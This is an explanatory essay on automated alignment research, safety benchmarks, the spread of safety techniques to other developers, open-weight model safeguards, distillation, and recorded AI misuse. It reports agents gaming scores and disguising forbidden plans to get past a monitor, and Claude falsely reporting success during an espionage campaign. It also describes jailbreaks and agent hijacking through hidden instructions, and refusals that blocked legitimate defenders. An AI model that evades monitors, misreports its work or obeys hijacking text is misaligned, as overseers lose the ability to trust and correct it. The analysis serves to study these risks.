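Frontier models now help to build their successors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the question of whether they can also help researchers with alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner followed in August 2026 with a detailed test, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. An earlier version made a stronger claim in its title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

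Researchers gave AI agents ten model faults to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a literature survey and a shared leaderboard, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again.

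The score came from three to five public benchmarks for each fault. On each benchmark, it measured how much of the distance to a perfect result the method had covered:

$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}.$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75 per cent of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these percentages across the benchmarks, which is zero if even one benchmark does not improve. They were not allowed to train the model on test data or on answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it significantly lowered the model's results in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

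The agents found methods that worked for all ten faults. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced almost every fault in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to new tests.

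Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the human ideas covered, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favoured the agents because they could test about 150 methods per fault and keep the best one, while the people could not test and revise their ideas. An Anthropic chart shows the agents closing 85 per cent of the deception gap and human researchers closing 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average over six people. The best automated method for deception was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

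The cost difference is harder to dispute. An agent cost about 4 dollars an hour to run, while a human researcher cost 150 dollars an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost 960 dollars, not counting the chips they trained on, compared with 1,200 dollars for one person's eight hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. However, most of what they produced refined published work. On sycophancy, for example, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variant of a technique from 2023.

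In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found about 2,400 training examples that closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. The test covered only the ten chosen faults and used the same kind of simulated conversation that Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve, so the similar scores do not mean that the two models were equally safe overall.

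### Where automated research is weakest

Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to check, and they did not test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. Some faults have no benchmark for the agents to work towards, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think this limitation is fundamental. Capability researchers can usually measure what they want to improve, but alignment researchers can't safely release a powerful model to see whether it does serious harm. They rely on indirect tests instead and must judge how much those tests show. Agents trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people fail to notice.

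Combining the tests is also difficult because they may share blind spots. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time. All three will miss it 0.1 per cent of the time if they are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they share the same blind spot. Shared blind spots are more likely when agents share training data and methods, so many agreeing studies could inspire more confidence than they deserve.

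There are already small signs of this trouble. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in some it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of three automated projects at Arcadia Impact, describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-heavy code changes. Researchers who read the logs often misunderstood what had happened.

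Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's written reasoning still tends to reveal its plans to cheat, but the company warns that this may not be true of future models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor. If this continues, capability research will make an existing safety technique less useful, and that loss should be subtracted from the research's safety benefit.

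Automation can also speed up capability research, which gets quicker and clearer feedback than alignment research. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will fall behind as a result. Capability research can therefore produce more safety knowledge than before while the shortfall grows.

### Do better safety scores mean more safety?

A developer might cite rising safety scores as proof that capability research makes models safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested in *Safetywashing* how far such scores reflect capability alone. They took a set of chat models' results on twelve capability benchmarks and extracted the single factor that best explained the differences between models. This factor accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on this factor with their ranking on various safety benchmarks. In the table, a higher safety score always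 means safer behaviour.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
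| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

Capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5 per cent on average, so the three safety benchmarks most correlated with capabilities behaved like additional capability tests. A developer could train a larger model, report a better TruthfulQA score and present it as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Even when the better score reflects a real reduction in accidents, other developers gain no safety technique to copy and would have to build a larger model too.

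The bottom three rows suggest that capability doesn't always bring safety, since more capable models were more sycophantic and behaved worse in the games. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability while scores on tests of behaviour may not, but they advise measuring how each benchmark relates to capability instead of relying on this distinction.

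Later studies broadly support the distinction. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily AI agents choose harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. But Wang and colleagues found that the relationship can depend on how one scores a single benchmark. R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Overall accuracy, with safe and unsafe records weighted equally, had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test, but the ability to recognise safe records had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that called every record unsafe would beat five of the 21 models on the benchmark's main score.

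Safety benchmarks may not agree with each other. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked models differently. The accuracy score on BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

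These findings cast more doubt on claims based on comparing older and newer models than on Chen and colleagues' results. Half an hour of training on one chip is unlikely to make a small model much more capable, so the improvement probably came from the safety method. Using several benchmarks and a hidden one also gives some protection against a bad test, though less if all the tests for a fault share the same flaw.

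### What else could the money have bought?

The safety benefit $s$ should include only safety knowledge that would not have arrived without capability research. In the three-country example with $s=3$ and $h=2$, developers chose 10 units of capability research and the optimum was 12. If half the safety benefit would have come without that research, $s$ is 1.5 and the optimum falls to 9, so developers are doing too much capability research.

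Nobody seems to have measured this share, but the history of RLHF suggests that dedicated safety research can achieve a lot with little money. The 2017 experiments used video games and simulated robots and needed at most a few hours of human feedback per task. They drew on earlier capability research but did not require building the most capable AI system of the day.

Automated safety research depends more heavily on the frontier, because the agents ran on a frontier model. But Anthropic had already built that model and sells it for many other purposes, so using it for safety research adds little cost. The question is whether to spend the next dollar on a still stronger model or on more safety work with the current one. Sonnet 5's success with a slightly stronger model suggests that there is still much to gain from the models already available. Repeating the experiment with agents from several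 generations of models would test this directly by showing how much their results improve.

After an earlier experiment with automated researchers, Anthropic concluded that designing good evaluations was replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. Evaluation design is dedicated safety research, and it is probably underfunded because the developer who pays for it shares the benefit with everyone who uses the evaluation. An extra dollar spent on it probably produces more safety knowledge than one spent on capability. The case for capability spending is strongest for dangers that no existing model shows, because more money for evaluations cannot replace a stronger model.

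Even then, the stronger model might come later. In the discussion of RLHF, one commenter argued that the safety researchers' work made no difference if other people would have developed the method anyway. The reply was that "doing things sooner matters a lot". Having most technology sooner does matter, but with safety knowledge the danger may arrive sooner too. Suppose researchers can develop a safeguard only with this year's strongest model, and need it ready for next year's. If capability research brings both models a year earlier, researchers can start on the safeguard a year earlier but also need it a year earlier, so they have no more time to work on it.

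Arriving early does help if the danger comes on a fixed date, for instance because a rival will build the more dangerous model next year regardless of what others do. Christiano also argued against waiting, because if developers held back methods like RLHF, people would underestimate what existing models could do, and progress would be more abrupt when somebody finally used those methods. A commenter answered that it would be better still if developers then agreed not to rush. Without such an agreement, a developer that waits may not delay the danger and may lose the chance to do its safety research first.

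## Do other developers adopt the safety techniques of frontier labs?

A safety technique protects nobody else until other developers use it. A developer can read about a technique, promise to apply it, build it into a product, and keep it working once customers have the product. The model's adoption rate counts only the benefit people actually get, so it depends on the last step. Most published evidence concerns the earlier steps and therefore tends to overstate adoption.

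### Techniques and tools that have spread

One well-documented case is training a model to follow written principles, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Constitutional AI* in December 2022. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The researchers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, an AI model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replace the human judgements of harmfulness used in RLHF. This saves money on human raters, which gives other developers a reason besides safety to copy the method.

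DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, copied Anthropic's constitutional approach. Its technical report on the V3 model, from December 2024, credits the approach and describes using V3's own votes on answers as feedback where no program could check whether an answer was right. DeepSeek reports that this improved performance in subjective evaluations. A safety technique therefore reached a foreign rival within two years, but the rival used it largely to improve its product. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", published the same month, trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. This resembles Anthropic's method, but OpenAI presented it as a different approach, so it is weaker evidence of a spillover.

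Classifiers that screen requests have spread too. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a model that checks requests and answers against a list of hazards. Nvidia built its Aegis classifier in 2024 by training Llama Guard further. More recently, the French developer Mistral released Shieldstral, which screens text and images against rules written in plain language. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Mistral claims that Shieldstral matches models seven times its size. Nvidia's use of Llama Guard is documented, but Shieldstral may only resemble earlier classifiers rather than derive from them.

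Frontier developers get some of the benefit from shared testing tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, free software for testing AI models, in 2024. Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, runs on Inspect. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used Inspect to test a leading Chinese model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Testing tools probably spread more easily than safeguards that change what a product will do, because testers benefit from sharing a tool and don't lose customers by doing so.

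### How far safety frameworks have spread

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models for severe risks and for responding if a model becomes too dangerous. METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company framework followed that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's first comparison of these frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. By the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), there were twelve.

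| What the policy contains | Number of policies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
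| Tests designed not to underestimate the model | 7 |

All twelve companies promise safeguards, but only eight say when they would stop developing a model. Five do not promise tests that bring out a model's full ability, and without such tests a model could cross one of its developer's thresholds unnoticed.

The policies also share much of their content. The dangers they most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI both set a threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with only basic technical training to make a biological weapon. Later companies probably borrowed from the early frameworks, which were public, but all the companies also faced pressure from the same governments. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so new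 frameworks from those companies are no longer clear evidence of voluntary adoption.

Frameworks are much rarer outside the United States. Eleven of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments are American, and nine of those had published a framework by December 2025. Only three of the other nine had done so: Cohere in Canada, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Naver in South Korea. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists no framework for 01.AI, MiniMax or Zhipu AI, the only Chinese signatories. The Next Web reports that Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, published no safety framework for its GLM-5.2 model in 2026 either.

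These counts give crude average adoption rates of 72 per cent of the table's nine elements for the American signatories and 22 per cent for the others. The second figure matters more here, because the model concerns benefits to other countries. It gives no credit for IBM's and Samsung's related documents, weights every element equally, and measures what companies promised, not how much protection resulted. The figure would be lower if it included DeepSeek and other Chinese developers that never signed.

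In China, risk testing has made more progress than company frameworks have. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a risk management framework in 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) updates the laboratory's tests based on that framework. The first round covered seven risks, including the three most common in Western frameworks, and came with proposed "yellow lines" and "red lines" that resemble Western capability thresholds. However, the laboratory doesn't control the companies that make China's most capable models. CAISI found that Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's results on coding benchmarks but none for cyber capability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

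### What tests of open-weight models found

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Accounts of its safeguards appear to conflict. The Next Web, relying on press coverage of tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

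CAISI got a more mixed result. It gave GLM-5.2 thirty requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of thirty publicly known jailbreaks. CAISI also gave it ten longer tasks that required developing a working attack on a known software flaw but stated no openly malicious purpose, and the model refused none of them. Both sets of findings make sense if GLM-5.2 mostly reacts to stated intentions. That kind of refusal may stop a careless amateur, but a criminal can avoid it by not stating a malicious purpose.

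GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models CAISI tested, but less often than the other Chinese models. It did better against hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email or document it reads. None of the publicly available attacks CAISI tried succeeded. When an automated system kept refining the attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed US models.

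Hijacking hurts the customer who runs the agent, while a cyberattack or biological weapon usually hurts strangers. Z.ai therefore seems to have done better on a danger its customers would pay to avoid, as the economics of externalities predicts. But one model is not enough to establish the pattern, and CAISI tested the downloaded version rather than Z.ai's online service, which may have additional safeguards.

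AISI reached a similar conclusion about misuse. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards hardly interfered with tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, but AISI overcame this by retrying a few times.

Z.ai took more precautions with its next model, GLM-5.3, which it warned in August 2026 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners early access. Anthropic had done something similar that spring, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai may have copied the idea or come up with it independently.

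The delay seems to have achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic produced the work, competes with Z.ai and was partly testing its own product, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. Still, it is consistent with what the two government institutes found for the previous model.

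### Why developers leave known safeguards unused

**Usefulness.** Safeguards can block legitimate users. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* describes an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face wanted to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to researchers who study defence, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. A developer that adds the same safeguards would lose some of these users to one that doesn't.

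People disagree about how much this helps defenders overall. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. The objection is strong for hospitals, which often can't fix known flaws quickly.

Safeguards also cost money, and low prices are a large part of what open-weight developers offer. On tasks that both models could reliably solve, AISI estimated a cost of 15.17 dollars per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.12 dollars for GLM-5.2. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost 12.50 dollars per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 0.28 dollars. If screening a task for misuse cost 10 cents (a hypothetical figure), it would raise the cost of Opus 4.6 by less than 1 per cent and that of DeepSeek V4-Pro by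 36 per cent. A smaller classifier would cost less, but the same safeguard would still raise the cost of a cheap model by a much larger percentage.

The law gives many of these developers little reason to accept the burden. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models but so far no open-source ones. Chinese rules bind Chinese developers, but Graham Webster of Stanford University says they are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse. A Chinese company could follow them and still release a model that helps with attacks abroad.

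Even a willing developer cannot make every safeguard last in an open-weight model. Monitoring, screening classifiers and bans on abusive users all require control over access, which the developer gives up by publishing the weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models with their safeguards deliberately removed. A separate classifier such as Shieldstral can protect a business that chooses to run it, but an attacker would leave it out.

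The developer of a closed model can also repair a safeguard that fails. Closed models do need repairs. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked across many kinds of request. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies after release. AISI thinks a combination of measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access could still reduce the risk substantially, though none of them guarantees safety. Openness also has safety benefits, because some research, including AISI's, needs access to a model's weights.

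### Best-shot and weakest-link protection

The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) why it matters how individual contributions to a public good combine. He imagined a round island where each resident builds a dike along one stretch of the shore. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everyone. If resident $i$ builds to a height of $q_i$, everyone's protection is

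$$\min(q_1,\dots,q_n).$$

This is a weakest-link good. For a best-shot good, Hirshleifer imagined several missile batteries defending a city against one incoming missile. A single hit is enough, so protection depends on the best battery, and the minimum in the formula becomes a maximum.

Scott Barrett applied similar categories to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). One country could deflect an asteroid for the whole world, but eradicating smallpox required success everywhere, because the disease could spread again from any country where it survived.

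Inventing a safety technique is a best-shot good, since one published discovery can serve every developer. Protection against misuse is closer to a weakest-link good, because attackers can choose the least protected model. Research spending by the leading developers can therefore supply the needed techniques but barely improve protection against misuse.

In Hirshleifer's theory, people provide weakest-link goods fairly well when they are all alike. Suppose a metre of dike costs each of three residents 5 and saves each of them 8 once all three have built it. Each gains 3 by building if the others do, so they only need to trust each other. Suppose instead that the third resident lives on a hill and saves only 2. The dike would still save the three residents 18 in total and cost them 15, but the third won't pay 5 to save 2. The other two could make up the difference of 3 and still be better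 off.

An open-weight developer whose model mostly harms people in other countries has little incentive to add safeguards. Its customers and its government may suffer some of the attacks, but its share of the damage is small compared with what the safeguards would cost its business. If frontier labs publish better techniques, the developer will not adopt them unless they become cheap enough, or useful enough to its own customers, to be worth adopting anyway.

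The comparison with the dike is not exact, because capability matters as well as care. A badly guarded model that can do little is not much use to an attacker. Let $k_i$ be how useful model $i$ would be to an attacker without safeguards, and $v_i$ the share of that usefulness its safeguards remove. The attacker's best option is then

$$\max_i\,(1-v_i)k_i .$$

CAISI's results on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working attacks, give a rough idea of $k_i$. With safeguards outside the model switched off, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 40.7, Opus 4.8 38.1 and GLM-5.2 21.4. If the closed models had perfect safeguards and GLM-5.2 had none, an attacker would be limited to 21.4 instead of 57.2. The leaders' safeguards are therefore valuable even when other developers don't copy them. But once the safeguards on Mythos Preview remove about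 63 per cent of its usefulness to an attacker, strengthening them achieves nothing, because the attacker would already do as well with GLM-5.2. If an unguarded open-weight model later scored 40, the score of the attacker's best option would nearly double, however strong other developers' safeguards were.

The capability gap can still provide considerable protection. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in a joint US and UK test in July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 did not manage to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. This protection lasts only as long as the gap, and a safety technique that other developers do not adopt does nothing to preserve that gap. For this reason, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts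 that restricting American developers would keep powerful AI from malicious users elsewhere.

The number of developers that use a technique is therefore a poor guide to its benefit. Suppose that full adoption would be worth 5 to a country, 2 from fewer accidents and 3 from less misuse, and that four out of five equally large developers adopt the technique. The country gets four-fifths of the accident benefit, or 1.6. If the fifth developer's model is just as capable and has no safeguards, attackers switch to it and the country gets no misuse benefit. The adoption rate, measured as a share of the full benefit, is then 0.32, although 80 per cent of developers use the technique. If the fifth model is weak enough that switching halves attackers' effectiveness, the country gets half the misuse benefit and the adoption rate rises to 0.62. The threshold of 0.4 from the earlier example lies between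 these two rates, so the capability of one careless developer's model could determine whether the other developers are doing too much capability research or too little.

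## How does frontier capability reach other countries, and what misuse has followed?

The faster capability spreads from the developers who reach it first, the more capable a careless developer's model can be. Some routes give people in other countries a model's full capability on the day of release, while others take months. The routes also differ in whether the original developer can still see and stop what people do with the model.

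### The routes abroad

The fastest route is for a foreign customer to buy access and send requests over the internet to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Every request passes through the developer's safeguards, and the developer can close the account of anyone who misuses the model. But developers don't sell everywhere. Anthropic, for example, offers no commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that resellers get around this ban with large networks of false accounts, opening new ones as Anthropic closes old ones. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

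Capability also spreads through published methods, and sometimes just through the news that something works. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, but explained little about the training. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with a detailed account of how to build one. Developers in the United States could read that account too, so published methods can spread capability in both directions.

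Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains part of the other's capability. A developer can train a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers, or have the stronger model write practice tasks or grade the weaker model's attempts. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Because distillation requires only access to a model's outputs, a competitor can buy that access as a customer and use it to gain part of the model's capability.

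Frontier capability also reaches other countries through open-weight release, which leaves the developer no control over how a model is used. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 mostly came from China, so US capability research reaches the users of those models only to the extent that Chinese developers built on it.

Theft is the remaining route. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit Chinese companies. Stealing a model's weights would be worse, because the thief would have the finished model immediately and could remove its safeguards. There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's weights.

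### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it calculated the lag by taking the best open-weight model available and counting back to the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better.

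To decide what counts as significantly better, Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. This test is generous, since a model that loses in nine out of ten recalculations still passes, and noisier data make the lag look shorter. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher than the older leader's, the lag grew to six months.

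The individual scores also suggest that four months is too short. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. By these estimates, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. Epoch AI also says its method may understate the gap because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading closed developers do not always release their best models.

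Misuse depends more on particular abilities than on average ability. In July 2026, AISI compared two Chinese models with earlier closed models on cyber tasks. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those a data analyst might manage to those that require deep expertise. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months earlier.

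AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and they have no active defenders. In internal tests of models from January to September 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months, so the gap in cyber ability appears to have narrowed.

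The US government's estimates cover a similar range. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in general capability. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, which implies lags of about six and four months, respectively.

| Who measured | What they measured | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | Best available each day | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
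| CAISI, May 2026 | General capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |

Estimates of the lag vary even more for GLM-5.3, which followed in August 2026. By Z.ai's own figures, reported by Axios, it beat the newest American models it was compared with at finding known flaws, which would mean no lag. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was four months older. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that GLM-5.3's score on an index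 of cyber benchmarks matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks with many dependent steps. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

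The shortest lags come from single benchmarks, which developers can train for and which may reward memorisation. In another Irregular test, models had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. Code that GLM-5.3 recalled from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original program can more easily find what changed. Closed models also recall training code, so this need not distort the lag, but it can make every model score higher than it would on unfamiliar code. For cyber ability as a whole, a lag of six or seven months is probably a better estimate than four.

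### How much of the progress comes from distillation?

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was distilling its models and disguising how it did so. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 false accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

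Anthropic says it traced the accounts with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. It also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the accused companies and argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip export controls, which it already supported. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since exchanged information about suspected distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. The Chinese government called the American accusations groundless.

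Fortune (2026) presented the dispute as partly about where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. American developers distill their own models and have trained on text whose authors never agreed to it. Anthropic's narrower complaint is that the accused companies used false identities to break its terms of service. For the economics, the legality of the practice matters less than how much capability it transferred.

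The number of exchanges gives a rough idea of how much distillation from Claude contributed. In its report on R1, DeepSeek said it had given much smaller models strong reasoning ability by training them on about 800,000 examples. Compared with that number, Anthropic attributes less than a fifth as many exchanges to DeepSeek, about four times as many to Moonshot, and about sixteen times as many to MiniMax. If the figures are right, distillation from Claude could have been important for MiniMax and Moonshot but was probably a minor input for DeepSeek, unless the exchanges were unusually valuable. DeepSeek could also have used other companies' models, as OpenAI alleged.

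Z.ai was not among the companies Anthropic named, yet it later released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai says GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved through longer and more varied training on tasks. If so, Z.ai may not have needed a stronger model to imitate. A program can often check whether an attack on a test system worked, so a model can improve through trial and error.

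Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so a Chinese developer would have found it hard to collect millions of its answers to train on. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 still came close to it on ExploitBench within about four months. Z.ai probably did not copy this ability from Mythos Preview itself, though it could have learned from other strong models that were on general sale.

Low training computation doesn't show that a model was distilled from another. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4.7, released in December 2025, took less than a seventh of the computation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released ten months earlier, and scored slightly higher on Epoch's index. Distillation can save computation, but so can better methods, and both Chinese and American developers have improved theirs.

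The misuse harm $h$ should include only harm that depends on a developer's research. Suppose a unit of American capability research appears to cause misuse harm of 2 in each other country, with 0.8 from direct sales and 1.2 from Chinese models that followed. If Chinese developers would have made half of their progress without the American research, the harm due to that research is 1.4. If they would have made all of it a year later, only a year's worth of the harm from Chinese models counts, plus any harm that defenders could have prevented with the extra year.

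### What misuse is on record?

There is strong evidence that models can help attackers, reasonable evidence that people have tried to use them this way, and thin evidence of resulting damage. Laboratory tests can show only that a model is able to help, and an actual attempt may cause no damage.

The best-known case of misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group responsible, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude against about thirty technology companies, banks, government agencies and other organisations in several countries. The attackers told Claude they were doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The attackers broke into only a small number of the targets, and Claude sometimes falsely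 reported success.

This misuse caused harm across borders, but security researchers outside Anthropic complained that the company published too little technical evidence for them to check its account. No public estimate of the damage exists. A capable state group would have attacked some of these targets without AI, so only the additional break-ins count as harm from the model.

A criminal case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 is closer to the hospital attack in the opening example. One hacker used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. The thefts did real damage, but the demands do not show how much money victims lost, because Anthropic did not say how many paid.

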